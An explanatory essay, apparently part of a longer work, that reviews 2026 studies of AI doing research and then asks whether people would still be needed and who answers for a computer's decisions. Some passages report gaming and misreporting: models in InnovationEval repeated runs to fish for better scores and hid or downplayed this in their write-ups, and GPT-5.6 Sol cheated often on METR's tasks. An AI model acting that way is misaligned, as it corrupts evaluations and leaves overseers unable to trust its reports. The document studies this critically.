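It is harder to say how much AI does alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *About FrontierMath* that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics by themselves. One example is their work on the unit distance problem, the question of how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. Epoch AI also keeps a list of unsolved problems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. It refused to count one solution because its authors could not separate their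 own reasoning from the computer's. One of them wrote that people had made some of the key mathematical choices.

These results also give little evidence of whether computers can choose a question, since mathematicians had picked out the problems over many decades. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that AI is using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. He says even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to finish it. Researchers might respond by keeping promising directions to themselves, which would make new problems even scarcer.

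### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments, separately from how well they write code. The eight tasks were in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it. The model then read the resulting report and decided what to try next. It could use up to 40 hours on one GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI models.

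Twenty-four human experts tackled the same tasks with the same coding agent and the same budget. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to beat. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed

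The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a score that both achieved, divided by the time the model took. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's, including salary.

The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, ignoring how long it took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated in the same way. The recent burst of progress is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good score,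 and less in how good their final results are.

In all these tasks, the models were improving a score that someone else had chosen, which is very different from the operator's problem. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by hiding the scoring method in four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts knew how the scoring worked.

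It is still impressive that the models coped at all. In almost every run they built their own test, and Opus 5.0 often did so by guessing what the hidden data looked like and finding public data to match. But *TasteVal* does not cover cases where there is no target to guess yet, such as a client who finds out what she wants by rejecting sketches.

Critics also say that AI models only recombine known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 submissions by how new their methods were, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined published components, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a component. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the test can't show whether people would invent more than models if both had longer.

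Models also design good studies in a field with no automatic scoring. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. The graders were AI models and doctoral candidates in the field. They preferred GPT-4's research design to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost every leading model from 2026 beat him. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which is weak evidence of cause and effect because the states may differ in other ways. Newer models looked for natural experiments, in which some accident sorts people or places into comparable groups.

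The contest was slightly unfair to Snyder, because many of his papers are decades old and condensing a paper probably removes some of what made it convincing. The proposals also had not been carried out, and a good design can fail when someone tries to find the data.

### Carrying them out

Computers can now reliably run experiments, at least small ones. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave AI agents 415 experiments to program and run, each designed to take no more than 45 minutes on one GPU. The agents completed 397 of them on the first attempt, in a median time of 12 minutes.

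Computers can also work for days on a problem when there is a score to improve. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models 153 times on a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, and some runs lasted eight days. Agents beat the human baseline. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced, though, that methods from such a contest would help train real models.

### Choosing a question

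Hall and Myers asked their graders which proposal would teach them more about something important, and the graders usually chose Snyder's. Even the newest models, which designed better studies than he did, mostly didn't pick better questions.

In Kanke's experiments, AI agents chose what to test. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Kanke had every experiment carried out, and three AI models judged the results. They rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new, which is a good yield for agents that were not told what to look for.

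The choices were rather unadventurous. About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight agents and teams that used the larger models wrote down the same experiment first. Of the 194 good experiments, 73 both went beyond the paper and struck the AI reviewers as ideas few researchers would have had.

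The agents were worse at telling which of their ideas were best. Each agent ranked its five experiments before seeing any results, and its first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the agent had written down first would have worked about as well as using its ranking. AI models supplied all the ratings, so the study has no human scores for comparison.

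In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with whole communities of researchers. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then checked how closely the proposals resembled the papers that people in those areas published in 2026.

An AI model summarised every paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another AI model compared each human paper with the most similar proposals under each heading, giving more weight to rarer kinds of match. The human papers matched one another on only 10.5% to 13.9% of this weighted total, depending on the area. Zhong and colleagues call that the human level. The agents reached about 18% of it, and 26% on a similar comparison of the earlier papers cited.

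The agents matched people's problems and motivations much more often than their approaches and plans. This seems to contradict Hall and Myers, whose models were strong on design and weak on questions. Part of the reason is probably that Zhong and colleagues used mostly small or cheap models. The scoring also differs, since an excellent design that nobody else thought of would get zero for approach in *IdeaTaste*, but a grader in the politics study could prefer it to Snyder's.

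### Is agreement with people a fair measure?

Researchers' choices of what to publish depend on fashion and funding as well as merit, so a model's proposals can differ from published work without being worse. To test whether they were worse, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers from 2026, without saying which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the human papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was wider for expected success, at 71 to 50, and widest for AI proposals that matched no human paper. This suggests that the unusual proposals were, on average, weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people had overlooked.

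However, the blinding was imperfect. Reviewers guessed that a document was AI-written in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers, so a general dislike of AI writing may have lowered some scores.

The same reviews show that a model's agreement with humans can be a poor guide to the quality of its ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas and so had the highest *IdeaTaste* score, but its proposals got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet the reviewers rated its proposals almost as highly as the published papers.

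*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested agreement more directly by showing AI models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every other model did no better than chance. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

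People reached 77% only after discussion and filtering. Baig and colleagues found that when the ten researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed with one another 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgements they now held with strong confidence. It rose again when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. People therefore outscored the models on a test that measured agreement with human judgements and used questions selected because people were likely to agree about them.

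Selection of this kind removes most of the hard cases. After the discussions, the researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of 353 comparisons between proposals on the same topic. Some selection is still reasonable, because a test needs right answers and some of the early disagreements came from misread proposals.

Some of the models' mistakes were unrelated to taste in research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

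A more basic difficulty was that Hall and Myers's human graders showed no consistent agreement about which politics questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful concept at all in a field like politics, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. Without a shared standard, a low score for the computer and a high one for Snyder are both hard to interpret. Rittel and Webber saw the same difficulty in town planning, but here it stops anyone from grading the test.

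Whether agreement is a fair measure depends on what the results are for. A laboratory that wants a model to stand in for its reviewers needs one that can predict their preferences, and the models of August 2026 were not good enough. Agreement is weak evidence of whose judgement is better, because a model with better judgement than the reviewers would score lower whenever it was right and they were wrong.

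Another way to judge research ideas is to try them out. Kanke cites work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared. Results are a better guide than opinions of proposals, but they mostly show whether an experiment worked, so people still have to decide whether it was worth doing.

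### Whole projects, and judging the result

A researcher who can do each part of a project may still fail at the whole if they don't notice that an approach isn't working and change course. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with a "shadow evaluation". They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading AI conference.

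One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data in a table had shifted away from what a model was built for. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The reviewers gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent did all the engineering. Nine of the eleven collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. Its first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the human authors' early ideas. But it tested them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked, got disappointing results, and gave up on them. In the personas project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it tried a few detectors that failed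 and concluded that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who wrote one of the original papers, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agent received plenty of criticism but failed to see which criticisms were fatal. It could ask other AI systems to review its drafts, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Its own built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, through about fifteen rounds of revision. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewers, and finished both projects with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Since both papers were bad, the results don't show whether the AI reviewers could recognise bad work or would have rejected anything.

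The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own approaches, which may have made them harder to please. The agent had to submit a paper even if it found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the test's design. But they repeated the project on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The main difference was that this agent spent all its money in just over two days.

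AI-written papers have sometimes done better with anonymous reviewers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. Kirgis and colleagues note that one version of it submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one of them scored high enough for acceptance. They do not think this proves much, because reviewing at AI conferences is so erratic. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

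Epoch AI's InnovationEval has a more objective score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for either model to have learned about it, and neither had internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

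Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until luck produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Jaffe and Sherburn saw a milder form of this weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The best human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

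Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still could not match its results. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only obstacle, and agents that reliably run small experiments may struggle to get a delicate method to work. However, SDPO is a published success, and many human teams with the same budget would presumably fall short of it too, so achieving 15% of its gain does not mean having 15% of a typical researcher's ability.

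Misleading results also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust.

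### What happens inside AI companies

The companies' own accounts sound more impressive. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

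These claims could be true even if the agents in the shadow evaluation were typical. Much of the work at an AI company is improving a score on a set measure, so a computer could lead a quarter of all the work while leading very little of the open-ended part. In one such project described by Anthropic, Claude worked by itself to train other models to do better on public tests for faults such as deception, but somebody else had decided which faults mattered and how to measure them.

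Leading a project is also different from deciding which projects a company should pursue. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies in early 2026, which found no sign that any of them left agents to choose research directions or allocate money. The assessment came several months before Anthropic's estimate, and practice may have changed since.

### Why the results differ so much

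One reason computers can prove famous conjectures but write a paper worth 1 out of 6 is that some answers can be checked more quickly and reliably than others. Checking a formal proof takes moments, so a model can try thousands of bad ideas before finding a good one. In InnovationEval the target was just as explicit, but each idea took hours of computing to test and the score depended partly on luck. In the shadow evaluation the agent had no score, only reviews it had to interpret.

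Checking also affects how models learn, because companies can train a model by rewarding its successes only if something can recognise them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably judged research could drive quick progress for this reason. Computers may therefore handle more kinds of problems well as soon as somebody builds a better way to judge the results.

People also exercise a good deal of judgement in stating a problem precisely enough for a computer to work on, and the mathematics results benefit from decades of such judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that *TasteVal* leaves out choosing problems worth solving. If that ability improves more slowly than the ones they measure, forecasts based on their trend will overestimate the pace of progress. At the chemical plant, a computer with the skills that *TasteVal* measures might be excellent at working out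 which checks would locate the leak, but the test gives the owners much less reason to trust the computer to decide what to protect first.

The age of the models explains some of the gap. Opus 4.8, which ran the shadow evaluation, had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, while Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, so a newer model might well have written better papers. But newer models did not always do better in these studies. In *IdeaTaste*, the two models from before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four later ones. The models Hall and Myers tested included Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

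Tests like InnovationEval also go out of date, and this is hard to fix because once a discovery is public, later models have probably been trained on text about it. Shadow evaluations avoid this by using a different unpublished paper each time, but each evaluation takes experts days to grade. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but all three models already have successors.

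## Would people still be needed if computers were better at everything?

The AI agents that failed at those research projects already have successors, and later ones may not fail. Suppose the owners of the chemical plant could buy a computer that found leaks faster than any operator, foresaw consequences better and never got tired. According to *The Boundaries of Automation*, by Fares Fourati, Hinrich Schütze, Eyke Hüllermeier and Iryna Gurevych, there could still be good reasons to keep people involved, most of which have little to do with the computer's abilities.

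### Three grounds for keeping people involved

The most familiar argument for keeping people involved is that people and computers are good at different things. For example, a computer might suggest promising recipes for a new snack, while people taste them. This argument holds only as long as the difference is useful. A computer with good chemical sensors might one day judge flavours as well as any panel of tasters, or learn to predict the panel's scores without any tasting. Fourati and colleagues therefore don't rely on this argument.

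Another reason to keep people involved is that taking part can be valuable in itself. A student who works through a proof learns something she wouldn't learn by asking a computer for a better one. A physician may want to approve a treatment herself because she will have to answer for it. This reason holds however good AI becomes, as long as people still care about taking part.

Many people do seem to care. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They asked each person how much of each of nine everyday tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task. People answered "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16%. For tasks involving mental health and emotional support, "none" rose to 32%.

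People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted only slightly less of it. Each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with wanting 0.08 points less automation, while each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with wanting 0.47 points more. Trust presumably depends partly on how competent people think the computer is, so much of today's reluctance might fade as computers improve.

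Fourati and colleagues' most important reason for thinking people would still be needed is target emergence, which occurs when the standard of success forms only in response to drafts. In such cases, even a perfect computer would have no target when it starts. They think this would be true even if people had no useful abilities that the computer lacked and didn't value taking part for its own sake.

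### Changing the picture, the procedure or the goal

Their main example is someone who asks a computer for a picture of a modern coffee shop. The person might then ask for a brighter version with a sharper background, which changes the picture. Or they might tell the computer to try several camera angles first and then improve the lighting in the best one, which changes the procedure. In both cases they still want a modern coffee shop. But after looking at a few pictures, they may realise that they would rather have a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The best picture so far then no longer meets their goal, even though the picture itself hasn't changed.

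The kind of change isn't always obvious. Someone who keeps asking for the picture to look "more human" may seem at first to be making small corrections, but turn out to want it to show a different sort of place.

In ordinary optimisation, the target is fixed at the start and each new picture is an attempt to get closer to it. Fourati and colleagues let the target change as well:

*G*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*H*ₜ)

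Here *G*ₜ₊₁ is the target in the next round, and *H*ₜ is the history up to round *t*. The history includes every earlier target, picture and procedure, everything the person and the computer did, how the person judged the results, and chance influences such as a lapse of attention. Φ is whatever process turns the history into the next target. Somebody who knows only the original request may therefore be unable to predict what the person will want later, and two people who make the same request but see different pictures may come to want different things.

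The equation describes the idea but is not evidence for it. Φ could be almost anything, so the equation fits a person who never changes their mind as well as one who changes it at random. How much the idea matters depends on which kinds of change are common, and Fourati and colleagues distinguish three:

- A target is *revealed* if the person had it all along but couldn't express it. A researcher may know what is new about her paper and still need several drafts to say it.
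- A target is *refined* if a vague aim becomes specific. She may set out to write a "persuasive" paper and come to see that she means a rigorous one that outsiders can follow.
- A target is *constituted* if the standard itself forms or gives way to another. A designer who wanted a minimalist app may compare several versions and decide that accessibility matters more.

A computer might guess a revealed target, like the big kitchen that the client never mentioned. The case for keeping the researcher involved therefore rests mainly on the other two kinds of target, especially constituted ones. Even then, she may be needed for only part of the work. Fourati and colleagues are happy for a computer to build the app once the designer has decided what it should be like.

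### Preferences that people make up as they choose

Psychologists had evidence that people form preferences while choosing long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in which gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
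| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose the two about equally often. They also had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of the gamblers who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, then ran an experiment designed to discredit this result. They dealt with thirteen possible objections, including that the original experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Slovic explains that naming a price makes people think about the amounts of money, while choosing makes them think more about the odds. When the prizes were things such as cinema passes and dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

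Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer. If they were looking up preferences they already had, both questions should have produced the same ranking. His paper opens with a story, quoted from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which one of three baseball umpires says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

This supports the claim that a target may not exist in advance, but it gives less support to the claim that people need to take part in forming it. If a gambler's preference depends on whether somebody asks for a choice or a price, it isn't clear why either answer deserves much respect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of the human ratings that companies use to train language models, distinguishes preferences that people build by weighing real considerations from "non-attitudes", where they have no view but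 answer anyway. The person who switched to the cosy café may have learned something about their own taste, or the order of the pictures may just have swayed them.

Reversals also disappeared in two later experiments, in which people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistent choices. Experience may therefore settle some preferences, and a computer could then learn them.

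Fourati and colleagues accept that a change of mind does not prove that a target emerged. They suggest giving experts the same brief for a scientific chart, showing them different sequences of designs, and seeing whether they come to judge charts by different standards. The existing evidence is weaker than such a test would provide. In a small study for *DuetUI* (2025), a system in which a person and an AI build an interface together, people's intentions took shape as they worked. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that chatbot users settle into narrow habits, but could not determine whether they had chosen those habits or failed to discover better ones. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes it as an axiom, without testing it, that people construct preferences through interaction. Some targets are plausibly constituted, but nobody knows what share of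 real work involves them.

### Could a computer predict where someone will end up?

A good enough computer might predict that the person will come to prefer the cosy café, and draw it straight away. The intermediate pictures would then be a waste of time.

Computers can't yet do this reliably. Researchers have tested "digital twins", language models that are given information about a person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins built from more than 500 of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers with 71.7% accuracy. That is about 88% of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers to predict what they say when asked again.

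But much of this success may come from predicting what people in general say. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given detailed personal information scored 0.748 out of 1, twins given only facts such as age and sex scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found something similar when predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer. Personal information improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of users in general.

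A future computer might do far better, so Fourati and colleagues offer a reply that does not depend on the computer's weaknesses. Suppose there are only two possible targets, the modern shop and the cosy café. In each round the person switches from one to the other with probability ε, for reasons that nobody could observe beforehand, such as a passing mood. Even an ideal computer can then predict each round correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. Its chance of predicting all *T* rounds correctly is therefore at most

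(1 − ε)ᵀ

If the computer has a 95% chance of being right about each round, its chance of getting all of twenty rounds right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a hundred rounds, it is about 0.6%. More computing power would not help, because the errors are due to chance.

This bound applies to the whole path, but the person only needs the computer to get the destination right. In this example, the destination is hard to predict too. After twenty rounds, the person still has their original target with probability (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2, or about 0.56, so a computer that guesses this target does little better than a coin toss. But that is because the person in the example keeps drifting back and forth and never learns anything from the pictures.

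Suppose instead that in each round the pictures have a 20% chance of converting the person to the cosy café, and that nobody who converts goes back. The computer's best guess about when the person will convert is right only 20% of the time. But the chance that the person converts within twenty rounds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, so the computer could draw the café immediately and almost always be right about where the person would have ended up.

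So the calculation shows that some people's paths are unpredictable, which is all Fourati and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show that destinations are usually unpredictable. Real people probably fall between these two examples. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of patients' wishes about end-of-life care, which found that most were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably.

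### Getting there without the journey

Fourati and colleagues have another reply, which works even if the computer perfectly predicts what a person would end up wanting. Someone who has just asked for a picture of a modern coffee shop and receives one of a cosy café may reject it, because they have not made the comparisons with alternatives that would have led them to like it.

The computer could add an explanation good enough to persuade the person. Fourati and colleagues answer that the explanation would then have formed the target, so the interaction has only been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange".

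This seems right, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. If reading one paragraph and agreeing with it counts as taking part, people could remain necessary in this sense while doing almost nothing. That would be little comfort to an operator whose job had shrunk to reading the computer's case for venting the tank and approving it.

Fourati and colleagues also think some influence by the computer is unavoidable, because any set of pictures draws attention to some possibilities and away from others. They call it manipulation when the computer steers people in a way that undermines their ability to notice, question or change the direction. They also warn of "target collapse", in which a system keeps offering the same few options and different people end up wanting much the same thing.

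### When an acceptable result would do

People don't usually insist on the exact result they would have reached after twenty drafts. A café owner who needs a picture for a flyer by noon may be happy with any of a dozen, and would find it rather tiresome to work out exactly what they want.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues more generally that it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of decision to a computer that misjudges what a person wants, if its other advantages make up for the error. Similarly, many people hire a financial adviser whose interests differ from theirs and whose fees they would rather not pay, but who knows enough about investing to leave them better off anyway. Target emergence makes some error likely, but not necessarily a large one.

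Sometimes there is no better option than a computer's prediction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a plan to train AI models to predict which treatment a patient would have wanted when the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. Relatives usually make this guess now, often inaccurately and under great stress. An early prototype was right up to 70.6% of the time, which its developers say is at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. The patient cannot take part in the decision, so the fair comparison is with another person's guess.

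*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that a computer's inferences about what a patient values must not replace the patient's own account when the patient is awake and able to give one. Past choices and medical records reflect past circumstances, and the patient's values may have changed since.

Aiming for an acceptable result is also safer when people can easily reject it. The café owner can throw away a bad picture, but if the computer misjudges what the villagers would accept, they will find out only after it has made the decision for them, when it is too late to reject the fumes.

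### Delegating the goals as well

People sometimes hand over the choice of goals too. A client may tell an architect whose work she admires to build whatever the architect thinks best. The architect still has to form a goal, but can do so without the client's involvement. If the client is willing to live with the result, it seems that a computer could in principle take the architect's place.

Fourati and colleagues don't rule out full delegation, because they limit their argument to targets that rest on the person's own continuing evaluation. People are needed to form a target only if the result has to satisfy their own standards as those standards develop. Most clients want that from a house, but this depends on their preferences, and a client who doesn't mind can delegate everything.

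She would normally keep the power to dismiss the architect. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this kind of power the test of whether an AI agent is working for anyone. If a person sets an agent's goals, or lets the agent set them, but can still override or revoke them, the agent acts under delegation. If nobody keeps that authority, the agent is autonomous, even if someone still owns it. On this definition, a person has delegated the choice of goals only if they keep the right to take it back.

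That right is worth less if the computer has also shaped what the person wants. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that language models carry values from their training and from company decisions, and that people who take a model's advice as neutral may adopt those values without noticing. Architects also influence their clients' tastes, but each architect designs a limited number of houses, while the same model may advise millions of people. The paper adds that AI advice can show people options they would never have considered, so it could either increase or reduce variety.

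### A test for delegating scientific work

Computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni take a different approach. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and then ask what science is for. They argue that one of its essential aims is for people, as a community, to understand the world in the service of human ends, and to pass that understanding on. An archive of correct answers that nobody could explain would not achieve this. From this aim they derive a test with two parts:

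1. **Human understanding.** Researchers should delegate a task only if the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people should keep the judgements about which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of this test and that she adopted it with minor changes. This passes the test if she and Mohseni can explain and defend the wording without Claude's help.

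The test allows a lot of delegation. Computers can do much of the checking of results, as long as researchers understand what the computer is checking. They can also search the literature for a systematic review, because the understanding comes mainly from putting the findings together. But in ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is the method, so a computer that took over the fieldwork would be doing a different kind of study.

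A computer-checked proof that no mathematician can explain is, in Heidari and Mohseni's terms, verified but not yet understood. People can still use such results, just as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked. But researchers should say in their papers when they rely on a result nobody understands, and funders should pay people to work out the explanation.

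One objection is that this could slow down research that would save lives. Heidari and Mohseni accept that requiring understanding has drawbacks. In exceptional cases, they would let researchers proceed without it to save time, provided that the people affected or their representatives decided this democratically, the researchers disclosed the lack of understanding, and the results had priority for later study. Even then, they would still require people to direct the research.

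They also consider an AI that understood human values perfectly. It might choose research questions better than funding bodies, which rarely consult the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni reply by analogy that even if a computer could predict an election with certainty, its prediction could not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from the voting. This answer is better than the one about unpredictable paths because it holds even if the computer predicts perfectly. However, it concerns who has the right to decide, and gives no reason to expect people to decide more wisely.

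*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It lists things that scientists cannot delegate, including posing the problem and taking final responsibility for the answer, and says that these are "constitutive of doing science". But a definition alone doesn't show that people would still be needed. If a computer posed its own problem and cured a disease, patients would not care whether its work counted as science.

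### Applying the test outside science

The two parts of the test do not hold equally well outside the laboratory. Understanding is one of the aims of science, but a chemical plant exists to make chemicals. Its owners would still need people who understood the plant well enough to notice when the computer was wrong and to run the plant without it. Heidari and Mohseni give the same practical reason for human understanding in science, and they admit that it would be weaker if people could verify that an AI was reliable and shared their aims. With such an AI, a parcel company could reasonably decide that none of its staff needed to know why its vans took the routes they did.

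Human direction is harder to give up, at least where a decision affects many people. A client can let an architect choose everything about her house because it is her house. But when a town is planning a bypass, a resident who lets a computer decide how much noise is acceptable can give up only her own say. Her neighbours would have to give up theirs themselves, even if the computer correctly predicted that they would agree.

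Even so, people don't have to make every decision. Heidari and Mohseni think communities should save full deliberation for important matters, as legislatures do, and delegate many routine choices under standards that people set and can change. At the plant, there would be no time for a meeting while the pressure was rising, so the villagers and staff would have to guide the computer in advance. A list of general principles may not be enough if they can work out what they would accept only by looking at specific alternatives. They might do better to go through a few imagined leaks together, with the computer showing how each choice would affect the village and the people in the control room.

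## Who should answer for a decision that a computer makes?

The plant's computer may one day vent the tank and put somebody in hospital, however carefully the villagers and staff guide it. That person will want to know why it happened and who will pay, and may also want an apology from someone who means it. A computer can produce the words of an apology, but many people would find them worthless. Some critics of AI conclude that computers should never make such decisions, even if they would make them well.

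### Weizenbaum's objection

The best known of these critics is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but she soon asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists hoped programs like it could treat patients, which horrified Weizenbaum.

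In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them. He recalled a debate in which John McCarthy asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because whether a computer ought to do a task is not settled by what it can know.

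Part of his case is that computers lack wisdom. He wrote that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This is a sensible rule, but the word "now" makes it depend on what computers can currently do, so it would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

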